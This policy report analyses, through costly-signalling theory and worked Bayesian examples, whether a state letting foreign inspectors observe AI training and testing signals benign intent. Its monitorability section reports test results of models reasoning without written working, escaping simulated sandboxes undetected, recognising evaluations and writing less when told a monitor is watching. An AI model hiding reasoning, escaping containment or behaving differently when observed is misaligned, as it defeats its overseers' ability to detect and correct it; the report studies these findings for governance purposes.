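# Accepting foreign checks on AI training and testing as a signal of benign intent

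## The question and the ideas it rests on

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) want to know what their rivals are building, and one way to find out is to send observers. In a procedural check, foreign observers establish whether a developer carried out the training and testing steps that its government had agreed to. A safety test, by contrast, assesses whether the finished model will behave well. Political scientists have long studied how a state can show a suspicious rival that it means no harm. Their theory of reassurance and costly signalling can be used to examine what a state reveals about itself when it lets such observers in.

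Suppose one state invites a rival's inspectors to watch a frontier training run and the safety tests that follow. During the run, which takes weeks or months, many thousands of chips work out the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up one of the most capable models. Nobody in either country has shown that a model that passes the tests is safe. The inviting state is the sender, because its choice to accept or refuse the check carries information, and the state that draws conclusions from that choice is the receiver. The receiver may learn something about the sender even though it will learn rather little about the model.

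### What the inspectors could see

Foreign inspectors could learn from training records which data went into the model, how long the run lasted and when engineers changed their approach. They could attend evaluation runs and compare the scores they see with those the developer later reports. They could also interview staff and read incident logs, which would list the times a model did something nobody had authorised. Meters and usage logs would show how much computing the chips did and when, so an undeclared second run on the same chips would leave some computing unaccounted for.

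Large developers already keep much of this material. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models. It covers the automated monitoring of training and evaluations, the sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) in which the company runs them, and the review a new model goes through before staff may use it. An inspector could ask to see each of these at work.

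Foreign inspection works only for claims that inspectors can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, therefore treats turning governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims" as a task in its own right. One such claim is that a training run used no more than the agreed amount of computing. Inspectors would also like to confirm that a model will never turn on its operators, but nobody knows how to check that.

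This limits what inspectors can see. They can record the size of the file containing the weights, but they cannot determine the model's aims from the weights. They cannot monitor a data centre they do not know about. After they leave, they cannot see what the state does with the model, which is what the receiver cares about most.

### Why the procedures guarantee little

Aircraft certification works roughly by setting out thorough steps that, if carried out faithfully, make an aircraft safe. AI has nothing comparable yet. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked on outside investigations of AI companies, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders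 can hardly tell whether training made the model better behaved or taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra also thinks that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, so talk of "verifying" them is scientifically premature.

Two findings from late 2026 support this. The first comes from METR, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. It called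 Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

This was a fairly light review, based only on the company's internal report, and deeper access might have settled more. METR soon got deeper access to study a related question, how much AI was speeding up AI research itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Much of the non-public evidence could be read in several ways, and researchers on both sides remained quite unsure which reading was right. So even friendly, technically expert observers with extensive private data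 reached a judgement that other experts could dispute. A rival's inspectors should not expect to do better. They could confirm that the sender had carried out every agreed step and still be no surer than METR was about the next, more capable model.

The second finding concerns how well AI systems can be monitored. On 2 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call a system monitorable to the extent that an overseer can catch it doing something undesirable. They reported that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

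One such property is that models tend to write out their reasoning, which a monitor can then read. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

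AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse without intervention.

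The most awkward result for foreign inspectors may be that models can suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2's reasoning raised the possibility of an evaluation in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was looking. A model may well recognise an inspector's safety test as a test, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic concedes in its own list of limitations that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

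### Two kinds of state and the problem of telling them apart

A state might watch these procedures, even though they guarantee so little, partly because the two states face what political scientists call a security dilemma. The steps one state takes to protect itself make the other less secure, even when neither wants a conflict. Suppose a state trains a model to find flaws in the software of its own power grid before attackers do. The same model can find flaws in a neighbour's grid. The neighbour, looking on from outside, sees a weapon and builds its own, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

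AI may make the dilemma more severe than usual. Some analysts expect that a large enough lead in AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning so much more power than its rivals that it could impose its will on them and keep doing so. A government that takes this prospect seriously cannot count on being able to correct a mistake about its rival later.

Theorists simplify the problem by imagining two types of state: a cooperative state, which prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other's restraint, and a hostile state, which prefers to exploit it. If both sides agree not to train the most dangerous kinds of model, the cooperative state will keep the agreement as long as it believes the other does too, while the hostile state will sign and go on training in secret. Real governments are more complicated, and they change, but the simplification helps show that a cooperative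 state will also race if it expects the other to cheat. From outside, it can then look much like a hostile state, with the same data centres and budgets.

Reassurance is the attempt to escape this position by convincing a rival that one's goals are compatible with its own. Announcements do little to reassure, because a hostile state would make the same ones. A foreign ministry's declaration that its AI programme is peaceful is cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice to send, whether it is true or false. Accepting foreign checks can also be cheap talk. If a government opens a laboratory where it has nothing to hide while the sensitive work goes on elsewhere, a hostile state could make the invitation as easily as a cooperative one.

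A costly signal, by contrast, changes beliefs because a state of the other type would lose too much by copying it. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have needed those divisions. Theorists call it separating when the two types act differently, so that observers can learn the type from the act, and pooling when both types act alike and observers learn nothing. A small formal model can state when an acceptance separates the types, which depends on how much each type would lose by accepting and on the probabilities involved.

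In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief on how governments and companies could make their intentions about AI credible. The brief sorted costly signals into four kinds. A government ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break, such as a promise to test its models. It sinks costs when it pays up front, for example by investing heavily in testing facilities. Instalment costs fall due over time. CSET's examples are continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of chips in data centres, and these come closest to the foreign checks discussed here. A sender pays reducible costs at the start and can recover them later, as with the extra expense of building models whose workings people can interpret.

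CSET defined costly signals by what a sender loses if it backs down or fails to keep its word. That is a sensible definition for promises and threats, but a signal can distinguish two types of state only if it costs one more than the other. If a hostile state would spend a billion dollars on a testing facility as readily as a benign one, building the facility shows the receiver only that the sender can afford it.

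A dispute about Anthropic shows that people can agree a company's safety measures were costly and still differ over what the costs prove about its motives. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic by listing things the company had done for safety at a commercial cost, including refusing to sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each item. Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticizes the company, accepted that the costs were substantial and rejected the idea of nefarious schemes, but thought other considerations had compelled Anthropic to act in several cases.

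### Evidence of safety and evidence of intent

A state's acceptance of a check may be good evidence about that state even if the check is poor evidence that a model is safe. The rest of this report depends on this distinction, and asking which two possibilities the evidence is supposed to distinguish in each case helps keep it clear.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones would pass a certain set of safety tests. A pass would then barely raise the odds that a model is safe, however carefully the inspectors watched. The findings of METR and AISI suggest that present tests may have a similar weakness, although nobody can give real figures.

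When the question is intent, the sender may be cooperative or hostile, and the evidence is that it agreed to the checks. The quality of the tests hardly matters here. A hostile state might also be using the inspected cluster of chips to train a model for attacks on the receiver's communications. Inspectors who come to watch a mediocre safety test will still walk past the machines, read the usage logs and talk to the engineers. This creates exposure risk, which is the chance that observation reveals something a hostile state is hiding, whether or not anyone designed the check to find it. A cooperative state doesn't face that risk because it has no such project. Its agreement can therefore be evidence of its intent even if the test that inspectors observe is worthless as a test.

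Conversely, proof that a model is safe would not show that the sender's intent is benign. If researchers invented a perfect safety test and the sender's model passed it in front of the inspectors, the receiver would know that the model does what its operators want. A hostile state wants this as much as a cooperative one does, because neither has any use for an AI system that escapes control. In a hostile state's hands, a reliably obedient model may be worse for the receiver than one that escapes control.

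Accepting a foreign check can carry a real risk for a state even when the procedure is unproven, because the inspectors might come across something the state wants to hide. The size of that risk depends on where they may go and whom they may question. If they see only a prepared room and a prepared screen, the risk is close to nil and the invitation is worth about as much as a press release. A sceptic could fairly call that kind of check a show, and therefore cheap talk, but the objection does not apply to all checks.

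In its relief, the receiver might easily make the opposite mistake of assuming that the sender's models are safe because the sender means well. A cooperative state can still lose control of a system by accident, and the receiver would suffer along with everyone else.

### The decision to accept and what the inspectors find

A check gives the receiver information at two points. The receiver learns from the sender's decision to accept or refuse before any inspection begins. Weeks or months later, it learns from the findings, which can count for or against the sender. For example, the chip accounts may add up, or an engineer may mention an undeclared project in an interview. A clean result deserves weight only to the extent that the inspectors would have noticed a problem if there were one.

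A hostile state hesitates to accept checks because of what inspectors might find, so if a check could never find anything, accepting it is also worthless as a signal of benign intent. But a hostile state may take the risk, accept and escape detection, in which case both its acceptance and the clean findings mislead. A cooperative state may also accept in good faith and then look guilty because its records are disorganized.

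Accepting foreign checks includes deciding the terms of access, and METR's work at Anthropic illustrates how much those terms can matter. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could redact any passage of the October review or veto its publication, though it did neither. The November study went much deeper into the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from that study's published text most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated purpose of taking out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's staff had seen the evidence and could publish their main conclusions and the fact that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers had to take a good deal on trust.

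A foreign inspector differs from METR because the inspector's own government is the competitor from whom such secrets need protecting, and redacting the published report doesn't help once the inspector has seen the original. CSET had already noted the tension between openness for signalling and the demands of security. For inspections, this tension becomes a transparency-security trade-off, because access that shows compliance also reveals secrets that a rival could exploit. Even a government with no hostile plans may refuse a check because it fears for its algorithms or network defences, so a receiver that treats every refusal as an admission of hostile intent will sometimes make an enemy of a state that was willing to cooperate.

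## How accepting a check can reveal a state's type

When a state accepts or refuses inspectors, its rival should ask how often a cooperative state would give the same answer and how often a hostile one would. A small model with invented numbers makes it easier to see which quantities matter in this comparison. The numbers are not estimates for any real country.

### What the answer should do to the receiver's belief

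Suppose the receiver initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the sender is cooperative (its prior). Suppose also that 90% of cooperative states would accept a certain check and that 60% of hostile states would too, perhaps because the inspectors would see only one building.

Out of 100 senders like this one, 40 are cooperative and 60 are hostile, and 36 of each type accept the check. An acceptance therefore raises the receiver's belief that the sender is cooperative from 0.4 to 0.5. Of the 28 senders that refuse, 4 are cooperative, so a refusal lowers the belief to about 0.14.

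Suppose inspectors instead have full access to the site, so that only 15% of hostile states accept, while the cooperative rate stays at 90%. Then 36 cooperative and 9 hostile states accept, and an acceptance raises the belief that a state is cooperative to 0.8. A refusal lowers it to about 0.07, because 51 of the 55 states that refuse are hostile.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write p for the prior, a for the share of cooperative states that accept and b for the share of hostile states that accept. The belief after an acceptance is then

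pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Working in odds is often quicker. The prior odds that the sender is cooperative are 2 to 3, and an acceptance multiplies them by a/b. This ratio is 1.5 for the one-building check, which makes the odds even, and 6 for the intrusive check, which makes them 4 to 1.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a verification procedure might not detect a violation directly, since the offending party might simply refuse to cooperate. However, a refusal is only weak evidence of hostility when most cooperative states would refuse too. Suppose a check is so intrusive that only 15% of cooperative states and 2.5% of hostile ones would agree to it. Acceptance is as informative as before, because the ratio is still 6, but a refusal lowers the receiver's belief that the state is cooperative only from 0.40 to about 0.37. A receiver that wants refusals to be informative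 has to propose checks that most cooperative states would accept.

### When the receiver can afford to relax

A more favourable belief is useful to the sender only if the receiver acts on it. Relaxing its guard might mean slowing a crash programme of its own, or lifting restrictions on chip exports. Say this gains the receiver 5 if the sender is cooperative and loses it 15 if the sender is hostile, with staying on guard counted as zero. If q is the receiver's belief that the sender is cooperative, relaxing pays on average when

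5q − 15(1 − q) > 0,

which means when q is above 0.75.

The acceptance that raised the belief to 0.5 is real evidence, but the receiver still shouldn't act on it, because it would lose 5 on average by relaxing at that point. At a belief of 0.8, it would gain 1 on average, which is a small margin for a decision about national security.

How strong the evidence must be depends on the receiver's initial belief. To raise its probability that a state is cooperative from 0.4 to 0.75, acceptance must be 4.5 times as likely from a cooperative state as from a hostile one. If 90% of cooperative states accept, at most 20% of hostile states can. A receiver that starts at 0.1 needs a ratio of 27, so only about 3% of hostile states can accept. A deeply suspicious government can therefore see the same acceptance as other governments, update correctly, and still be wary.

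### When each type of state accepts

The acceptance rates so far have simply been assumptions. They ought to follow from what each type of state stands to gain and lose.

Suppose the receiver's trust is worth 10 to a cooperative state and 14 to a hostile one, which benefits from reduced tension and can also exploit a less wary rival. Accepting the check takes 6 away from either state's total, whatever the reasons, and a state that refuses gets zero. If accepting earns trust, the cooperative state gains 10 − 6 = 4, so it accepts.

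The hostile state has something to hide, and the inspectors uncover it with probability d. If they do, it loses the 14, because nobody trusts it any more, and pays a penalty of 26 in the form of sanctions, a hardened rival or whatever else follows. Its expected gain from accepting is

14(1 − d) − 6 − 26d = 8 − 40d.

The hostile state's expected payoff from accepting is positive only if d, the probability that the check exposes it, is below 0.2. If d is higher, the hostile state refuses while the cooperative state still accepts, so each state's answer reveals its type before any inspection takes place. In practice, some cooperative states would refuse for fear of exposing their secrets, and some hostile states would take the risk and accept. For example, 90% of cooperative states and 15% of hostile ones might accept.

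When d is below one in five, a hostile state would want to accept if accepting led the receiver to relax. But if every hostile state accepted, the receiver's belief that the sender is cooperative would stay close to 0.4, and it would not relax. With d = 0.1 and a receiver that waits for the findings before deciding, about a quarter of hostile states accept in equilibrium. Of the senders that accept and pass inspection, 75% are then cooperative, which leaves the receiver indifferent between relaxing and not relaxing. If it relaxes about 68% of the time, a hostile state expects to break even by accepting, so it has no reason to change its behaviour either. A cooperative state still gains slightly from accepting, so it always accepts.

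Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) derives one of the same kind in a different model of conflict. Over a range of signal costs, bad types imitate good ones just often enough to hold the receiver's belief at its cutoff. This reassurance is imperfect, but in that model the option of sending costly signals makes conflict less likely to break out between two well-meaning sides.

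Even this partial separation fails once d drops below about 0.07, when the check can hardly expose anything. The receiver would have to relax at least 60% of the time to offset the cooperative state's loss of 6 from accepting, and at that rate every hostile state would want to accept too. The receiver would then stop trusting acceptances, so even the cooperative state would stop accepting.

### Why a higher cost can make the signal worse

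Raising the common cost of acceptance to compensate for a weak check can make acceptance evidence of bad intent. If the cost rises from 6 to 11, the cooperative state would lose 1 by accepting, even if acceptance earned complete trust, so it refuses. The hostile state's expected gain from accepting is 3 − 40d, which is still positive if d is below 0.075. Below that value, only hostile states would want to accept.

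A receiver that understood the situation would not be fooled, so the hostile state would have no reason to give anything up. The receiver at risk is one that uses a rule of thumb and trusts any rival that has visibly given something up.

If both types faced the same burden, the cooperative state would bear up to 10 to earn trust, and the hostile state would bear up to 14 − 40d. The table shows which states would want to accept the check if doing so earned trust.

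| Chance of exposure (d) | Highest common cost a hostile state would bear | Common cost of 6 | Common cost of 9 | Common cost of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | both | both | hostile only |
| 0.15 | 8 | both | cooperative only | neither |
| 0.25 | 4 | cooperative only | cooperative only | neither |

A common cost does sometimes help distinguish the two states. When d is 0.15, raising the common cost from 6 to 9 deters the hostile state but not the cooperative one. This works only because the risk of exposure has already made the hostile state less willing than the cooperative state to accept the check, which happens once d exceeds 0.1. With no risk of exposure, the common cost would have to exceed 14 to deter the hostile state, and the cooperative state would have dropped out at 10.

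Without the common cost, a check that is free for an honest state still separates the types if it would expose a hostile one more than 35% of the time. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) states the general principle that a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one. Acceptance is therefore informative only if it costs a hostile state more than an honest one, by enough to outweigh the hostile state's greater desire to be trusted.

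Yoder argues that reassurance is still hard in practice, because the best-known reassuring acts leave even an honest state more vulnerable. Well-meaning states then hold back, and hostile states can do the same without standing out. In the last column of the table, a cooperative state would refuse.

### The original model: education that teaches nothing

This idea comes from labour economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. Both groups can buy education. It doesn't make anyone better at the job, and an amount y costs the less productive group y but the more productive group only y/2.

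The employer pays 2 to anyone with an education level of at least 1.5, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied that long would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they skip school and take the wage of 1. A more productive worker is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they study. The employer's rule therefore sorts every worker correctly, as it would with any level between 1 and 2.

A degree can show which workers are able even if it teaches them nothing, much as accepting a safety procedure can show which states have little to hide even if the procedure is unproven. Both signals work only if sending them is harder for those who have less of the quality the receiver cares about, which Spence calls the critical assumption.

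He also showed how signalling can fail even when that assumption holds. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the employer assumes that anybody with less than 0.4 units of education belongs to the less productive one. Everyone then gets 0.4 units and earns the average wage of 1.5, so the employer can't tell from education which group a worker belongs to. Nobody gets less education, because a worker who did would earn only 1.

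Accepting foreign checks could likewise reveal little about a state's type. A receiver might already put the chance that the sender is cooperative at 0.8 and treat a refusal as proof of hostility. If the check is weak, both cooperative and hostile senders accept it to avoid suspicion. The receiver then learns almost nothing, and its belief stays at or very near 0.8, even though the inspection regime looks healthy from outside.

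Spence shows that signaling can also fail when the signal comes only in a few fixed amounts. If workers can get either one unit of education or three, one is too little to tell the groups apart and three is more than the able group will accept. Negotiators could face a similar problem if the only possible checks were a guided tour and a complete copy of the weights, and they would then need to devise a check between the two.

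### Why a declaration cannot do the same work

Talk can sometimes be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver does not and can describe it without giving anything up. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender gives a vague answer, reporting only the range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests, the more the receiver can learn.

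Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives the example of an employer who has a well-paid job for an experienced applicant and a poorly paid one for a beginner. Any applicant might exaggerate their experience to get the better-paid job, but a beginner has a good reason to be honest if that job is flying an aircraft and the other is serving drinks on it. Trager notes that cheap talk conveys nothing when two players' interests are completely opposed.

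On the question of intent, the hostile state and the receiver are close to that extreme, so a declaration of peaceful purposes leaves the receiver's belief at 0.4. Their interests are more aligned on accidents. If a state tells its rival "our model got out of its sandbox, and this is how", the rival may well believe it, because a similar escape in the rival's country could hurt both of them. Two governments could therefore exchange quite useful safety warnings without learning anything about each other's intentions.

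A check changes the kind of communication that is possible. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into two approaches: cheap talk, which Crawford and Sobel studied, and models that assume information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but cannot lie about it. Letting inspectors read the usage logs moves a state some way from cheap talk towards verifiable information, but only to the extent that the logs are genuine.

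Trager points out that game theorists call a signal "costly" only if the cost comes directly from sending it. A signal is costly if the sender pays $100 to send it, but costless if it is free to send and leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender, even though the sender ends up equally poor. Much of the penalty of 26 could be of this second kind, since it is the receiver that retaliates. The separation condition is the same either way, because the hostile state subtracts the same amount.

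### Kydd's model of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied costly signalling to states that distrust each other. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He used the result to discuss Gorbachev's policy at the end of the Cold War.

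*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out the model with simple payoffs. Two states simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, a cooperative state gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. If a state defects while the other cooperates, it gets 1 if it is cooperative and 2 if it is hostile. A state of either type loses 1 if it cooperates while the other defects, and both get 0 if both defect. Each state knows its own type but can only estimate the probability that the other is cooperative, which Kydd calls trust.

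If the game is played only once, a hostile state always defects. A cooperative state that believes the other is cooperative with probability t expects 2t − (1 − t) from cooperating and t from defecting, so it cooperates only if t is above one half. Two cooperative states that each put this probability at 0.4 will therefore both defect.

Kydd's solution is to play the game twice, with different stakes. The first round is worth α times as much as the second, and cooperative states cooperate in the second round only with a partner that cooperated in the first. A hostile state can cheat in the first round, which gains it 2αt on average, or pretend to be friendly and cheat in the second, which gains it t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α on average. It does better by pretending only if α is less than 2t. A similar comparison shows that a cooperative state with trust t below one half will risk cooperating in the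 first round as long as α is less than 2t/(1 − 2t).

When trust is 0.4, a first round worth between 0.8 and 4 times the second separates the types. If it is worth less, hostile states sometimes cooperate in it too, and if it is worth more, no state will risk cooperating. The upper limit stays above the lower one however small t becomes, which is the basis for Kydd's optimistic claim that two well-meaning states can always find a suitable first step.

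However, the range of first steps that allows separation can be very narrow. When trust is 0.1, the first step must be worth between 0.20 and 0.25 times as much as the second, and governments rarely value concessions that precisely. If they cannot scale the first step down at all (α = 1), separation is impossible when trust is below one quarter.

Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, had raised a similar objection, which they call the Goldilocks problem. A friendly gesture either carries so little risk that a hostile state would copy it or so much that a friendly state would avoid it. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on people in a laboratory and found some support for his mechanism, since moderate stakes worked best, as he predicted. But the effect was much smaller than the theory implied, and low initial trust was a bigger obstacle than it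 should have been.

Kydd's result also holds less generally for foreign checks. In his model, both types lose the same amount if a partner exploits them, but only the hostile state gives up a gain by behaving well in the first round, so the cooperative state is always more willing to take the risk. A hostile state that accepts inspectors may not give up any such gain, because it may be able to continue its plans in another building. The cooperative state is then more willing to accept inspectors only if they are likely enough to find something. With the numbers used earlier, that chance must be more than one in ten.

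### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, drew a related distinction in 1970, before Spence or Kydd. As Snyder summarises it in *Robert Jervis*, signals are things an actor can say or do "on the cheap" to create an impression, while indices are evidence that is too hard to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. A foreign minister's speech is a signal, but a country's electricity supply is an index, because a state cannot run a vast data centre on power it does not have.

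Snyder equates Jervis's signals and indices with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. Spence borrowed Jervis's terms but used them a little differently. For him, an index is an attribute that a person cannot change, such as age, and a signal is anything they can change, including an expensive education. The same costly act can therefore be an index in Jervis's sense and a signal in Spence's.

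Both signals and indices are useful for understanding foreign checks. The decision to accept is a signal in Spence's sense because the sender is free to choose it. Its credibility depends on how many indices it lets inspectors examine. Power meter readings and the number of chips in a hall are hard to stage, while a staff interview is easier to rehearse and a slide presentation is purely a signal. The sender's past treatment of inspectors is also an index, since nobody can alter it, and a receiver can consult it before the sender answers.

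### The assumptions that carry the result

The separation condition depends most on the assumption that both sides know the payoffs and agree on d. A hostile state acts on its own estimate of the risk, and it knows where its secret project is. Suppose the receiver thinks the inspectors have a 30% chance of finding the project, while the hostile state knows the chance is 5%. The receiver expects only cooperative states to accept, so it treats acceptance as proof and relaxes. But every hostile state accepts too, so the share of cooperative states among those that accept is still 40%, and relaxing loses the receiver 7 on average. If hostile states instead overestimate the inspectors, the receiver benefits, because some states that could have hidden their projects will refuse the check.

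How often the check must expose a hostile state to deter it from accepting also depends on the other payoffs. If the state expects a weak international reaction, so that the penalty for exposure is 6 instead of 26, the check must expose it two times in five. The state would also accept a higher risk of exposure if it stood to gain much more from deceiving the receiver.

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities from imperfect observation of its actions and from uncertainty about its beliefs. The calculation above covers doubt about the sender's preferences and, through d, some of the difficulty of observing the sender. It leaves out the case in which a cooperative state refuses a check because it wrongly thinks the receiver has already made up its mind.

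Governments also do not come in two fixed types. One might sincerely want limits on self-improving AI while building cyber weapons to use against the rival whose checks it accepts. Yoder observes that receivers often cannot tell which issue motivates a friendly act, and that hostile states have reason to encourage the more flattering interpretation. Accepting checks might therefore accurately show that the sender shares the receiver's fear of accidents without revealing its intentions on other issues. The model also assumes that a state's type is permanent, so it cannot describe a state that accepts checks in good faith and later changes its mind.

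Finally, the model assumes a single, unified sender and a single receiver. In practice, acceptance may be a bargain between a foreign ministry that wants a treaty and a security service that has arranged to keep the inspectors away from its own machines. There may also be more than two states involved. Trager's later article, *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, shows that this gives states additional, costless ways of communicating their intentions, including through what a third party to the dispute says. A receiver that can learn something from the sender's allies and neighbours may not need to base its judgement on the inspection alone.

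## What observation costs, and which state it costs more

In the model, accepting a check costs benign and hostile states 6 each, and a hostile state also risks exposure. For a real government, that 6 would combine several costs, which would not always be the same for the two types.

### What a rival could learn or steal

The most obvious loss for a state that accepts inspection is know-how, because the training records that inspectors read may contain lessons from months of failed experiments. How much the state loses depends on how far ahead it is, and hardly at all on its intentions. A peaceful state with the world's best training methods would lose more than an aggressive state with ordinary ones.

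Observation also makes it easier to steal the weights. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre could learn about the vulnerabilities of the hardware and the security systems around it. *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) notes that extracting a powerful model might take only one compromised device. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. Both types of state have much the same reason to worry about theft.

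Inspections could expose military and intelligence work, and a hostile state has more of it to hide than a cooperative one. A cluster that trains a commercial chatbot one week might analyse satellite photographs for a spy agency the next. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million each, so an inspector at an American developer could come across defence work without looking for it. A cooperative state would want to keep such work private even if all of it is defensive. A hostile state would want to hide the same kind of work, as well as anything it is preparing against the receiver.

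Inspectors would also learn about a state's computing capacity. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, warns that a monitor could find out how quickly a state can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks lie. Patterns of outages might show how reliable the national computing base is. Revealing this hurts a weak state most, since its rival may have been overestimating it. It also hurts a hostile state that is counting on surprise.

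### Delay and opposition at home

Nuclear inspectors can plan their visits around the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, explain that AI offers no such estimate, because nobody can predict well what a given amount of training will produce. Inspectors might therefore have to visit very often or stay on site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes heavier measures, such as confining research to secured sites without personal devices and running monitoring software on work computers. Such inspections and restrictions would slow honest and dishonest engineers alike. The delay would matter more to a state racing for a lead on the inspected machines than to one that had moved that work elsewhere.

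A government that accepts a check must also persuade its own companies, generals and voters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, concedes that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may block a scheme before technical limits do. A hostile government might find this persuasion easier, because it can tell its generals in private that the inspectors will see nothing important, while a cooperative government that means to open its sites cannot. However, the political scientist Vaynman argues in a recent book that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible, and that states which had expected deception then take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification.

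### Four ways to pay

The four kinds of cost that CSET applied to AI come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020). The paper classifies costs by whether the sender incurs them immediately or later, and by whether they depend on the sender keeping its word.

A sender incurs sunk costs at once and instalment costs later, whatever it does next. If a country builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost, and guards and maintenance are instalment costs that recur every year. Quek also counts the continuing risk of an accident as an instalment cost. Tied hands impose a cost only if the sender breaks its word. A sender recovers part of a reducible cost if it keeps its word. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost because they are expensive to build but reduce the cost of the threatened war if it comes.

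In this scheme, leaks, delays and the risk of theft are instalment costs, since they continue for as long as inspections do. A chip inventory that the sender hands over on the first day is a sunk cost. Domestic opposition is closest to a reducible cost, because a government that takes a political risk can recover its standing if it keeps the agreement and the agreement works. The penalty for hiding a hostile project ties the sender's hands, because it comes later and falls only on a state that has such a project.

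| Cost of observation | Kind of cost | Which state it costs more |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked training methods | Instalment | Neither type; the technological leader loses most |
| Greater risk of weight theft | Instalment | About equal |
| Exposure of defensive military or intelligence work | Instalment | About equal; depends on what shares the machines |
| Exposure of a hostile project | Tied hands | Hostile state only |
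| Knowledge of capacity and bottlenecks | Sunk, if declared at the start | The weaker state, or a hostile state that relies on surprise |
| Delay | Instalment | About equal; heavier on a state racing on the inspected machines |
| Domestic opposition | Reducible | Depends on the political system; possibly lighter for a hostile state |

These entries are judgements about typical cases, and any of them could be wrong for a particular government. Still, only one of the seven costs falls on the hostile state alone.

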